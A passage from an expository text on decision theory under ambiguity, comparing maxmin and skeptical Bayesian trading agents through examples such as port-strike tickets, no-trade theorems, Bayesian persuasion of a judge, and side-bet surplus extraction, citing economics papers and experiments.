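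A set of priors can allow the probability of a strike to change from month to month. It can contain every process in which that probability, given everything that has happened so far, stays between 0.3 and 0.6. The guarantee then holds in each month, even if the process has trends or cycles or an enemy steers it within those limits. A single prior gives only one probability after each possible history, so it cannot be right about all of these processes. The guarantee still fails for the alternating process, whose probabilities of 0.15 and 0.75 are outside the limits.

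An agent that guards against a wrong model does not always take smaller positions. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004) derived the best portfolio for an investor who suspects that the assumed model of asset returns is wrong. They compared it with the Merton rule, a standard formula for a risk-averse investor who trusts the model. The suspicious investor may put a larger share of wealth into risky assets overall than the Merton rule would, and with two such assets, holding more of one goes with holding less of the other. An owner could therefore be wrong to expect a cautious agent to give counterparties less to exploit.

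### The price of caution

The agent gets its guarantee by turning down some good trades. Dow and Werlang proved their no-trade result for an investor whose wealth is certain and whose utility function is concave or linear. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate the theorem with an asset that pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one. An investor who puts the good state's probability between 0.4 and 0.7 values the asset at 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 at worst and 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 at best, and neither buys nor sells at any price in between.

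Chateauneuf and Ventura also study a model in which the weights on events need not add up to one. They show that an investor has such a band exactly when utility is concave and the weights on an event and its opposite never add up to more than one. The maxmin agent gives a strike a weight of 0.3 and no strike a weight of 0.4, the lowest probability in each range. These add up to 0.7, and the missing 0.3 makes the band 30 dollars wide on a 100-dollar ticket. Dow and Werlang show that the band widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

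To measure the cost, let v be what the ticket pays on average, l the agent's lowest valuation, and c the least that an honest seller would take for it. A sale creates a surplus of v − c, which the two sides divide through the price. The maxmin agent buys only below l, so

lost surplus = v − c if l ≤ c < v, and 0 otherwise

The shipping firm would sell its ticket for 35 dollars, so with v at 45 and l at 30, the missed trade loses 10 dollars of surplus. If honest sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, the average lost surplus per seller is (v − l)² / 200, or about 1.13 dollars. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance between v and l, a little caution loses very little. An agent with a lowest valuation of 43 loses 2 cents per seller on average.

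Whether caution saves money overall depends on the share of dishonest sellers and the prices honest sellers ask. Suppose that every honest seller asks the lowest price it would accept, that an honest seller's ticket pays 45 dollars on average, and that the Bayesian agent knows this. The remaining sellers have worthless tickets and ask just under each agent's limit, so the Bayesian agent loses nearly 45 dollars to each of them and the maxmin agent nearly 30. Caution saves 15 dollars per dishonest seller and costs 1.13 dollars per honest one, so it is the better policy if more than about 7 per cent of sellers are dishonest. If all the honest sellers ask between 30 and 45 dollars, caution costs 7.50 dollars per honest seller and is better only if more than a third of sellers are dishonest. An owner who knows neither the share nor the prices cannot tell from the guarantee which policy is better.

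Caution prevents more trades when both sides are cautious. If two maxmin agents both have a range of 0.3 to 0.6 and nothing at stake, each issues tickets only above 60 dollars and buys them only below 30, so they never trade. Anthropelos and Schneider (2022), in *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, find that when traders have identical or sufficiently similar beliefs, the best equilibrium is one without trade. They connect this with liquidity dry-ups, in which trading in a normally busy market nearly stops. In their model, traders who differ only in their attitude to ambiguity can still gain from trading with each other. For example, a maxmin agent that owns a ticket will sell it for 38 dollars to a Bayesian agent that values it at 45.

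### Keeping wealth over time

Losses and missed gains both eventually affect wealth, so economists have asked which investors still have money after a long time in the same market. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) restates the old argument behind the usual answer. When rational and irrational traders disagree, the rational ones win money in the events they consider likely, and over time the irrational ones disappear.

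A simple case shows how this happens. Two investors save the same share of their wealth and have logarithmic utility. They can buy claims that pay out if the port closes and claims that pay out if it stays open. One gives a strike its true monthly probability, 0.45, and the other acts as if it were 0.6. Relative to the first investor's wealth, the second's is multiplied by 0.6 / 0.45 in a month with a strike and by 0.40 / 0.55 in a month without one. The average change in its logarithm is

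0.45 · ln(0.6 / 0.45) + 0.55 · ln(0.40 / 0.55) ≈ −0.046

so in the long run the pessimist's relative wealth halves about every 15 months.

A maxmin investor whose wealth would suffer from a strike acts as if the probability were 0.6, the top of its range, so it fares as the pessimist does. *Living with ambiguity* (Condie, 2008) proves a general result of this kind. If the economy has aggregate risk, meaning that its total wealth is uncertain, and at least one expected-utility investor has correct beliefs, then the consumption of a maxmin investor who meets a further technical requirement will almost surely fall towards zero. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) summarises the exception. The maxmin investor can survive alongside such an expected-utility investor only if the true distribution lies strictly inside its set of distributions and it is completely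 insured, in which case it has no long-run effect on prices.

This does not contradict the guarantee, because an investor in a risky economy does not start from a riskless position. Like the owner who pays 59 dollars for a ticket worth 35 to cancel a loss at the port, the investor accepts each trade for reasons that are good by its own standards, but its wealth falls behind that of the investors who take the other side.

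Condie's comparison also favours the expected-utility investor. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) point out, in the working-paper version of *Survival with Ambiguity*, that this investor knows the correct distribution while the maxmin investor does not, so the maxmin investor may vanish through ignorance instead of caution. They cite results by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley that, in complete markets, equally patient expected-utility investors survive if and only if their beliefs are correct, so wrong beliefs would eliminate them too.

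Their own model gives everybody the same information, correct beliefs and the same patience, so that only attitudes to ambiguity differ. It uses the smooth-ambiguity rule, with φ as the concave function that makes unfavourable candidates count for more. If investors can learn the true distribution over time, or if the economy has no aggregate risk, the ambiguity-averse ones survive without affecting prices in the long run. When ambiguity persists and there is aggregate risk, the outcome depends on the shape of φ. The published version, *Survival with ambiguity* (2014), shows that ambiguity-averse investors survive, and even drive the expected-utility investors out of the market, if their aversion falls as they get better off and

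−φ‴/φ″ ≥ 2 · (−φ″/φ′)

The left side measures how strongly ambiguity makes an investor save, and −φ″/φ′ measures how much the investor dislikes ambiguity. A logarithmic φ meets the condition. Investors whose ambiguity aversion stays constant or rises as they get better off survive only if there is no aggregate risk.

The winners in this model survive by saving more, especially when they are close to ruin, and not by trading better. Unless they are fully insured, they act on distorted probabilities, which always lowers their chances of survival compared with an expected-utility investor who has the right ones. An agent that trades on its owner's behalf does not usually decide how much the owner saves, so it may have the distorted probabilities without the extra saving. Investors in these markets also trade at common prices, and nobody who knows the port will stay open singles out an agent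 and offers it a ticket.

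## Bayesian agents that treat an offer as evidence

In strategic skepticism, a Bayesian agent treats every offer, claim or silence as evidence about what the counterparty knows and wants. For example, a stranger who singles out the agent and offers it a ticket has a reason for doing so, and the agent can take that reason into account. Several economists and statisticians argue that an agent with a single prior can protect itself this way at least as well as a maxmin agent can with its range of probabilities.

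### An offer to sell is bad news

The argument has four steps.

1. The stranger may know something about the port that the agent does not.
2. Strangers with such knowledge offer tickets for sale more often when the port is likely to stay open, and ask to buy them more often when it is likely to close.
3. An offer to sell is therefore evidence that the port will stay open, and a request to buy is evidence that it will close.
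4. A Bayesian agent conditions on all its evidence, including the offer.

An agent that gave the strike a probability of 0.45 before anyone approached it will therefore pay less than 45 dollars for a ticket and charge more than 45 to sell one. Its buying and selling prices differ even though it is not ambiguity-averse.

The size of the gap depends on how many strangers know the outcome. Let p be the agent's probability before the offer and λ the share of strangers who know what will happen. These strangers sell only when the port will stay open and buy only when it will close, while the others trade for reasons of their own. After an offer to sell, the probability of a strike is p(1 − λ) / (1 − λp), as in the previous section. After a request to buy, it is

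P(port closes | request to buy) = p / (1 − λ(1 − p))

| Share of strangers who know the outcome | Agent buys below | Agent sells above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| 10 per cent | 42 | 48 |
| 25 per cent | 38 | 52 |
| 48 per cent | 30 | 61 |
| All | 0 | 100 |

A Bayesian agent that thinks 48 per cent of strangers know the outcome buys and sells at almost the same prices as the maxmin agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.6. The two differ when the stranger cannot choose a side. Suppose a broker fixes the price at 40 dollars and makes the stranger take whichever side the agent leaves. The offer then gives no evidence about the port, so the Bayesian agent buys the ticket and expects to gain 5 dollars, while the maxmin agent still refuses to trade.

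The founders of Bayesian theory knew about this problem. Morris quotes Ramsey's remark that proposing a bet to someone may change that person's opinion, and a footnote in which de Finetti warns that people who accept bets may be better informed. He also quotes a textbook example in which you announce a 95 per cent chance of rain to a room full of meteorologists and they all rush to bet with you, which would presumably make you change your estimate.

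Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, used the idea to defend expected utility against Ellsberg's examples and those of Maurice Allais, which involve known probabilities. Kadane argues that neither set of examples is a paradox if the decision maker gives some probability to strategic behaviour by the person making the offers. For the urns, suspecting that the experimenter knows the mix is not enough, because the subject may bet on either colour. But suppose the subject thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the experimenter will rig the draw from urn B after hearing the bet. A bet on either colour from urn B then wins with probability 0.45, so urn A is better for both colours.

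### How much disagreement a bet needs

Morris analyzes a bet in which both sides reason this way. Two people disagree about how likely an event is, and each sees a private signal between 0 and 1. High signals are more common if the event will happen, with the density of a signal s being 2s if it will and 2(1 − s) if it won't. A third party sets the odds, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

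Suppose two people can bet on an event at even odds. Before seeing their signals, one thinks its probability is 0.75 and the other thinks it is 0.25. If the first person ignored the other's reasoning, they would bet on the event after any signal above 0.25. But the second person agrees to bet against it only after seeing a low signal, so their agreement is evidence against the event. In equilibrium, the first person bets only after a signal of at least 0.5, and the second only after a signal of at most 0.5.

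With these signals, two people never bet unless their prior odds differ by more than a factor of four. If one person gives the event a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1, the person betting against it must have prior odds below 0.375 to 1, a probability of about 0.27. When the disagreement is smaller, each person would treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence against their own view and decline.

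Unlike a maxmin agent, such an agent may buy at one price but refuse a lower one. In one of Morris's examples, two people each see a good or bad signal, which is right two times out of three. The first person's prior that a ticket will pay 100 dollars is 5/6, and the second's is 1/2. After a bad signal, the first person will buy the ticket at 70 dollars, refuse it at 65, but buy it at 55. At 70, the second person sells whatever their signal, so the sale reveals nothing about it. At 65, the second person sells only after a bad signal, and that bad news outweighs the 5-dollar discount. Morris shows that such reversals can arise whenever there are finitely many possible signals, and disappear when signals vary smoothly enough.

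According to Morris, Bewley rejected mutual suspicion as an explanation of why people don't bet, finding it hard to reconcile with how fond people seem to be of their own decisions. Morris suggests that if we can explain each of a person's refusals by hidden information, but only by assuming that the counterparties know something different each time, then the person is probably averse to ambiguity.

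### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that two traders who have already made every trade that benefits both will not trade again after one of them learns something new. This holds whatever institution they trade through.

Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem has three main conditions. The traders are not risk-loving. No trade contingent on the relevant events could make one of them better off than in their starting position without hurting another. They also agree on how likely each piece of information is, given each event, though they may disagree about how likely the events are. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, if it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a trade, every trader is indifferent between that trade and none. If the traders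 are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade at all.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the traders all accept a trade after receiving their information, and at least one of them expects to gain. Let R be the set of circumstances that they commonly know to contain the true one. Whatever a trader has learned within R, that trader finds the trade at least as good as no trade. The traders could therefore have agreed in advance to make this trade only if R occurred. Averaged over everything each trader might learn, this agreement would have looked at least as good as no agreement for all of them, and better for at least one. This contradicts the assumption that no agreement could improve on their starting position.

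Milgrom and Stokey also give an example, which we can recast as a one-dollar bet between our agent, which bets that the port will close, and the stranger, who bets that it will stay open. There are five possible situations, and both sides know these probabilities:

| Situation | Port closes | Port stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
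| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The agent can tell only whether the situation is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. The stranger can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. The actual situation is 3.

If both are naive, they bet. The agent knows that the situation is 3 or 4, so it gives closure a probability of 0.20 / 0.30, or two thirds. The stranger knows that the situation is 2 or 3 and gives a probability of two thirds to the port staying open.

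The agent still bets after reasoning one step about the stranger's beliefs. It works out that the stranger would accept in situation 3, and also in situation 4, where the stranger would give the port a 5/9 chance of staying open. The stranger's acceptance therefore seems to give the agent no new information.

The protection comes only with further steps of reasoning. In situation 1, the stranger knows that the port will probably close and refuses. So if the agent knows that the situation is 1 or 2 and the stranger accepts, it must be 2, where closure has a probability of only a quarter, and the agent should refuse. The stranger can reason in the same way. The agent refuses in situation 5, so if the stranger knows that the situation is 4 or 5 and the agent accepts, it must be 4, and the stranger should refuse. Both therefore accept only in situation 3, where the chances are even, and an agent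 with any aversion to risk declines.

This reasoning helps the agent only if the stranger also reasons this way. A naive stranger would accept in both 3 and 4, and the agent would win two times out of three, for an expected gain of 33 cents. An agent that overestimated the stranger's sophistication would turn down this good bet.

The theorem also does not cover a counterparty that has another reason to trade. Because the shipping firm needs cash, trade can improve its starting position, and both sides gain if the agent buys its ticket for 35 dollars.

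### Assuming the worst of silence

Counterparties can also choose what to show the agent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that a skeptical buyer can make an informed seller reveal everything if the buyer can check the seller's claims. Milgrom returned to the subject with John Roberts in 1986.

Suppose every seller of port tickets has a confidential report on the talks with the dockers. The report puts the chance of a strike at 20, 45 or 70 per cent, all equally common. A seller may show the report or withhold it, but cannot forge it. The agent pays what it believes the ticket is worth.

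If all sellers withheld their reports, the agent would pay the average value of a ticket, 45 dollars. A seller with a 70 per cent report would do better to show it and receive 70 dollars. Once those sellers show their reports, a ticket without one is worth either 20 or 45 dollars, so the agent pays 32.50. Sellers with a 45 per cent report then do better to show theirs too. Only sellers whose tickets are worth 20 dollars still withhold their reports, and the agent pays them 20.

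An agent that kept paying 45 dollars for tickets without a report would lose 25 dollars on each ticket worth 20. A maxmin agent whose set contains all three probabilities immediately pays 20 for a ticket without a report, because that is its worst-case value, and doesn't need to consider the seller's motives.

The skeptical agent has the advantage when some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of them never received a report, and that their tickets are worth 45 on average. Sellers with good or middling reports still show them. Out of every six sellers, three have no report and one is hiding a bad one, so a ticket that comes without a report is worth

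(3 × 45 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 38.75

The Bayesian agent pays up to 38.75, loses money to the seller who is hiding something, and makes it back from the other three. An agent that always assumes the worst would offer 20, which an honest seller with no report would probably refuse. The benefit of being suspicious of silent sellers therefore depends on how accurately the agent estimates how often they have something to hide.

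Skepticism is also much less useful when the agent cannot check what it hears. If sellers can simply say that the talks have collapsed, they will all say so, and the agent learns nothing. Suppose each seller knows the true value of the ticket and will sell it for 80 per cent of that value. At a price of 45 dollars, sellers with tickets worth 70 stay away, because they want at least 56. The remaining tickets are worth 32.50 on average, so the agent will pay no more than that, and sellers with tickets worth 45 leave too, because they want at least 36. Only the worst tickets sell, at about 20 dollars. The agent has made no mistake and lost no money, but about 85 per cent of the possible gains from trade are not realized. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's account of used cars.

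### The Ellsberg urn as a game

If people avoid unknown odds because they suspect the person offering the bet, they should avoid them less when that person wants them to win. *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015) tested this with 104 people, who bet on the color of a ball drawn from a container of 30. Ten balls were red, and the other 20 were black or yellow in unknown proportions. Each winning bet paid 4 euros. People chose first between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Someone who wants known odds picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, which have chances of one third and two thirds.

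In two of the three treatments, another participant filled the container in private. In the benevolent treatment, this person earned whatever the bettor won. In the malevolent treatment, this person earned 12 euros minus the bettor's winnings. In the standard treatment, the experimenter filled the container, and the instructions did not explain how.

| Treatment | Bettors | Chose known odds both times |
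|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 31 | 22.6 per cent |
| Malevolent | 33 | 48.5 per cent |
| Standard | 40 | 57.5 per cent |

Game theory predicts a difference of this kind. Known odds guarantee the bettor an average of 4 euros. Someone who backs black in both choices wins an average of 5.33 euros if all 20 unknown balls are black, but only 2.67 if none is. An enemy would leave the black balls out, whereas a friend would try to guess the bettor's colour and fill the container with it. In the benevolent treatment, more fillers put in only one colour, though often not the one the bettor had picked.

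A maxmin agent with a fixed set of priors would have made the same choice in every treatment, because the bettors all had the same information about the colours. Dominiak and Duersch point out that the worst-case rule builds an expectation of hostility into the agent's preferences, so the agent is equally pessimistic whatever the other person's incentives.

The benevolent treatment differed significantly from both the malevolent treatment (p = 0.039) and the standard one (p = 0.004). The malevolent and standard treatments did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people see the usual Ellsberg experiment as a game against the experimenter. But those two groups had only 73 people in total, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Also, 45.5 per cent of the bettors in the malevolent treatment bet on one of the unknown colours, which a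 player in a pure-strategy equilibrium would not do. Dominiak and Duersch suspect that some of them ignored the other participant.

In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) had participants generate the uncertainty for each other without any stake in the result. Each of 418 people in Zurich sent one of two symbols to the others, and could bet on which symbol most of the others had sent or on a fair coin. In 14 of 16 sessions, bets on symbols were more popular than bets on the coin. The participants' stated valuations had little effect on their pay in these sessions, but Chen found the same preference when they chose one bet for money. However, people tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, so they may have thought they could guess what others would do.

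There is also evidence against the explanation from motives. Chen reports an experiment by Oechssler and Roomets (2015) in which balls fell through a maze of nails to determine the urn's contents. Student volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing what the device was for. Most subjects still avoided the unknown odds, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that they may have done so because the experimenters told them the purpose was to make the contents unpredictable.

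Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think, like Morris, that people apply to the urn a habit of caution that works well elsewhere. In their account, it works well where somebody else can manipulate the odds, as when buying a used car or betting on a horse. Their explanation does not require subjects to suspect anyone in the laboratory. On this view, Ellsberg's subjects are making a mistake, and the theory of rational choice should not accommodate it.

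Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Yoram Halevy's finding that ambiguity aversion is associated with difficulty combining probabilities. Among subjects who could not reduce a two-stage lottery to a single set of odds, 95 per cent were ambiguity-averse, whereas 96 per cent of those who could were indifferent to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the basic Ellsberg experiments cannot show whether ambiguity aversion is a misapplied habit or a taste. They argue that a misapplied habit explains Halevy's finding better, because abler subjects are better at judging when a habit applies. But the finding doesn't show that the habit comes from experience with dishonest counterparties.

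### Mistakes about the counterparty

An agent that has to trade can lose money by being cautious out of habit instead of judging the other side's motives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Richard Zeckhauser's view that typical investors are not cautious enough when the other side knows more, and too cautious when the other side is just as ignorant. A maxmin agent with a fixed range makes both mistakes, because its price is the same in both cases.

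If the skeptical Bayesian agent knows roughly who is selling, it will pay nothing for a ticket from an insider who sells only when the port will stay open, and up to 45 dollars for one from a shipping firm that merely needs cash. The maxmin agent will pay either seller up to 30 dollars, so it can lose 30 dollars to the insider and it turns down the firm's ticket at 35 dollars.

But the Bayesian agent's estimate can be wrong. If it thinks that 10 per cent of strangers are insiders when half of them are, it will pay up to 42 dollars for tickets that are worth 29 on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will offer no more than 29 and drive away sellers with good tickets. An ambiguity-averse agent whose set of priors allows for any share of insiders up to a half, and which assumes the worst, also buys only below 29. Its designer could set a different limit for each kind of counterparty,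 but the agent would then have to work out which kind it had met, as the Bayesian agent does.

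## How a counterparty uses a Bayesian agent's known or mistaken beliefs

A skeptical Bayesian agent that correctly estimates how many of the strangers it meets are insiders can still do badly against a counterparty who knows its probabilities and utilities. These determine the agent's choices, so the counterparty can work out how it will respond to any piece of news or any contract. Of the methods below, persuasion and side bets work even if the agent's beliefs are correct. The others depend on a mistake by the agent and can cause it much larger losses.

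### Persuading a judge who knows the odds

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed in 2011 how far someone can steer a Bayesian agent by choosing what information it gets. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) gives the judge's payoff as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the prosecutor's as 1 for any conviction. The judge therefore convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the kind of investigation and commits to reporting its result honestly. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty.

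The prosecutor does better with an imprecise investigation. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. It then reports "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases, and exactly half of those defendants are guilty. The judge is indifferent, and if we assume that she convicts when indifferent, she convicts 60 per cent of defendants. No investigation can produce more convictions. The judge's probabilities after the reports must average out to the 0.3 she started with, and each conviction needs a probability of at least 0.5, so

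0.5 · P(conviction) ≤ 0.3

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that the prosecutor can gain in this way whenever the prior is below 0.5. At higher priors, the judge convicts everyone without an investigation.

Out of 100 defendants, the judge correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is right 70 times. She would also have been right 70 times by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor has changed her verdicts without making her worse off than she would be with no information. This is true of any Bayesian agent that understands how the reports come about and has the right prior, because it could always ignore them:

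Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ E[u(a) | m] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

The left side is the value of choosing the best action a after each report m, and the right side is the value of choosing one action in advance.

The judge may still lose surplus to the prosecutor, as measured by the shortfall T. If she could credibly refuse to convict below a probability of 0.9, his best investigation would accuse only one in 21 innocent defendants, and she would be right about 97 per cent of the time. Her shortfall is therefore about 0.27, and it arises because the prosecutor knows she will convict on even odds.

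The prosecutor's plan requires precise knowledge of the judge. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes he knows her utility perfectly. If he designs the investigation for a threshold of 0.5 and she actually requires 0.51, she acquits everyone. To be safe against a threshold of 0.6, he must choose a more informative investigation and accept a conviction rate of 50 per cent. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor doesn't know the prior either. He observes the verdicts of past judges and works out which priors could explain them. He then applies a worst-case rule himself, picking the investigation that does best against the worst of those priors.

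*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes how a prosecutor could use a judge's beliefs in written argument. He openly admits it when a defendant is clearly innocent, which makes the judge more willing to trust him in doubtful cases.

The prosecutor might do even better against a maxmin judge. Cheng (2021), in *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion*, discusses a result by Beauchêne, Li and Li that a sender facing a maxmin receiver can gain strictly more by making the information ambiguous.

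The Bayesian judge loses her guarantee if her prior is wrong. Suppose only 20 per cent of defendants are guilty but she still believes that 30 per cent are. The same investigation leads her to convict about 54 per cent of defendants, of whom only 37 per cent are guilty. She is right 66 per cent of the time, but would have been right 80 per cent of the time by acquitting everyone.

### Side bets that take a buyer's surplus

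In the daily sale described earlier, only the buyer knows whether the item is worth 100 dollars that day or 60, so the seller charges 60 and the buyer gains 20 dollars a day on average. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a buyer can gain nothing from such private information if it is correlated with something both sides will see later.

Suppose that a market index comes out every evening and reads either "low" or "high". On a 60-dollar day, the buyer correctly gives "low" a probability of 2/3, and on a 100-dollar day, 1/3. It is easier to think of these as two buyers, a low-value one and a high-value one. The seller designs a bet that pays the buyer x dollars if the index reads "low" and costs the buyer 2x if it reads "high". Its expected value is

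low-value buyer: (2/3) · x − (1/3) · 2x = 0

high-value buyer: (1/3) · x − (2/3) · 2x = −x

The seller now offers the item for 100 dollars, or for 60 with the bet attached. A high-value buyer who pretends to be a low-value one saves 40 dollars on the price but expects to lose x on the bet, so pretending gains nothing once x reaches 40. When x is 40, a buyer who takes the cheaper offer pays 20 dollars if the index is "low" and 140 if it is "high". This costs the low-value buyer 60 dollars on average and the high-value buyer 100. The seller collects the item's full value, an average of 80 dollars a day, as it could from the buyer that used a learning algorithm. But this buyer has made no mistake, and neither offer it accepts loses it money on average.

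Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, set out the general construction. For each type of buyer t, with value v(t) and beliefs π(t), the seller looks for a bet z(t) that is fair according to π(t) and loses money according to every other type's beliefs. The seller then charges

c(t) = v(t) + α(t) · z(t)

with α(t) large enough to put off everyone else. This works whatever the buyers' values are if and only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called convex independence. If the public signal has at least as many possible readings as there are types, almost every combination of beliefs meets the condition. Lopomo and colleagues call this a puzzle, because it implies that private information is often worthless to the people who have it.

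The condition fails if we add a third buyer who values the item at 70 dollars and gives "low" a probability of 1/2, halfway between the other two buyers' probabilities. Any contract based on a two-valued index then costs this buyer, in expectation, the average of what it costs the other two. A contract that deters the other two must cost the low-value buyer at least 60 dollars and the high-value buyer at least 100. It therefore costs the third buyer at least 80, which is more than the item is worth to them, so they refuse it. The seller must either lose this sale or leave some buyer a surplus.

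The bets also expose buyers to large losses. A buyer who values the item at 60 dollars pays 140 dollars for it one time in three. Lopomo and colleagues list risk aversion, limited liability, budget constraints, collusion and competition among the reasons full extraction can fail.

Buyers may also be able to gather more information before they choose, a problem Laohakunakorn studies in a doctoral thesis. If our buyer could see the index early, it would take the cheap offer only when the index read "low" and would pay 20 dollars. The seller's average income would fall to about 43 dollars a day, less than the 60 from a simple price. In a related setting, *Selling supplemental information* (2025) finds that a data broker selling to a customer with private beliefs can take the full surplus when the customer has two possible actions, but generally cannot when there are many.

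To set the terms, the seller must know each type's value and beliefs. If the low-value buyer gave "low" a probability of 0.6 instead of 2/3, the buyer would expect the cheap offer to cost 68 dollars on average and would turn it down. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that, under a similar condition, a designer who faces infinitely many types can get arbitrarily close to full extraction but may be unable to reach it exactly. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) examines designers who cannot assume that agents' beliefs are correct, and describes auctions in which such a designer can take the whole surplus only by excluding lower-ranked types from winning.

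### Side bets against a range of probabilities

A buyer without precise probabilities should be harder to bet against. Give both buyers an error margin e, so that the low-value buyer's range for "low" runs from 2/3 − e to 2/3 + e and the high-value buyer's from 1/3 − e to 1/3 + e. Both follow the maxmin rule. If "low" has probability p, the bet is worth

p · x − (1 − p) · 2x = 3px − 2x

This is smallest when p is smallest, so the low-value buyer values the bet at −3ex and will accept it only if the seller cuts the price by 3ex. The price cut makes the cheap offer more tempting to the high-value buyer, but that buyer now values the bet at −x − 3ex, so the two effects cancel and x = 40 still deters the high-value buyer. The seller earns 100 dollars from the high-value buyer and, if the midpoints are the true probabilities, 60 − 120e from the low-value one, for an average of 80 − 60e a day.

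With a margin of 0.1, the seller earns 74 dollars a day, and the low-value buyer keeps 12 dollars on average. The high-value buyer, who kept 40 dollars under the simple price, still keeps nothing. Side bets remain profitable for the seller until the margin reaches 1/3.

Lopomo and colleagues obtain a stronger protection, but their buyers follow Bewley's rule instead of maxmin, so they prefer one contract to another only when every prior agrees. The seller therefore has to make the cheap offer unattractive to the high-value buyer even at the most favourable probability, 1/3 + e, which requires a larger bet:

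x = 40 / (1 − 6e)

The low-value buyer's discount of 3ex grows with x. When the margin e is 0.1, x is 100 and the discount is 30 dollars. When e is 1/6, the two ranges touch at 1/2, and no bet is large enough to separate the buyers, because the cheap offer would have to cost at most 60 dollars at that probability to satisfy the low-value buyer and at least 100 to deter the high-value one. At larger margins, the seller can offer only one contract to both buyers. If the seller also thinks the midpoints are right, the best such contract is a flat price of 60 dollars.

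| Margin e | Seller's daily income, maxmin buyers | Seller's daily income, buyers who need every prior to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 76 |
| 0.10 | 74 | 65 |
| 0.20 | 68 | 60 |

More generally, if the buyers' beliefs meet the convex-independence condition, full extraction is possible when the margin is small enough but not when it is large enough. Lopomo and colleagues count extraction as full if the buyer's surplus is zero under at least one of its probabilities, so a buyer can still gain on average when extraction is full by their definition.

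Their result also depends on how a buyer chooses between contracts that it cannot rank. Extraction requires much less if the seller needs only that no other contract beats the intended one under every probability in the buyer's range. It is then enough that some choice of one probability from each buyer's range meets the condition. In our example, 2/3 and 1/3 meet it whatever the margin. An agent with a wide range could therefore lose its protection if it settled unranked choices in the seller's favour.

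Ambiguity can also make buyers easier to exploit. Lopomo and colleagues describe a 2009 result by Subir Bose and Arup Daripa for auctions where each bidder's value is independent of the others', so there is no correlated signal to bet on. Without ambiguity, the seller's best auction leaves a surplus to all but the lowest-value bidders. When the bidders are maxmin agents, the seller can take almost all of the surplus with a modified Dutch auction. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it, so a bidder who waits for a lower price risks losing the item. A maxmin bidder judges that risk by the strongest rivals it considers possible, so it tends to pay more.

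### Betting against a wrong prior

A seller can make a buyer lose money on average only if the buyer's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the low-value buyer still believes the index will read "low" with probability 2/3, when the true probability is 1/2. The buyer thinks the bet is fair at any size, but it costs the buyer x/2 on average. With x at 40, the buyer pays an average of 80 dollars for an item worth 60, and with x at 100 it pays 110. Only the buyer's funds and risk aversion limit the loss. The seller has to know the direction of the buyer's error, but not its exact size or the buyer's value.

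An agent can escape by learning. Suppose our agent's probability of 0.45 for a strike rests on 20 past disputes, nine of which closed the port, and it adds each month's outcome to this record. The true probability is 0.2. After n months, its estimate averages

(9 + 0.2n) / (20 + n) = 0.2 + 5 / (20 + n)

A stranger who sells the Bayesian agent a ticket every month at just under its estimate gains nearly 25 dollars on the first ticket, 10 on the ticket sold after 30 months and 5 on the one sold after 80. Over the first 80 months, the agent loses about 815 dollars, compared with 2,000 if it never learned. A maxmin agent with the same record and a margin of 0.15 around its estimate pays 15 dollars less for each ticket. If its estimate follows the average path, it loses about 60 dollars in total over the first 14 months and nothing after that.

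An agent that starts out more confident learns more slowly. If the 0.45 estimate were based on 200 disputes instead of 20, the Bayesian agent would still overpay by about 18 dollars per ticket after 80 months.

### A model that fits the past

More data helped this agent because it gave some weight to every possible strike rate. Consider another agent that considers only two rates possible, 0.35 and 0.55, and thinks them equally likely. It also starts with an estimate of 0.45. The true rate is again 0.2, and each month the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.35 over 0.55 changes on average by

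0.2 · ln(0.35 / 0.55) + 0.8 · ln(0.65 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

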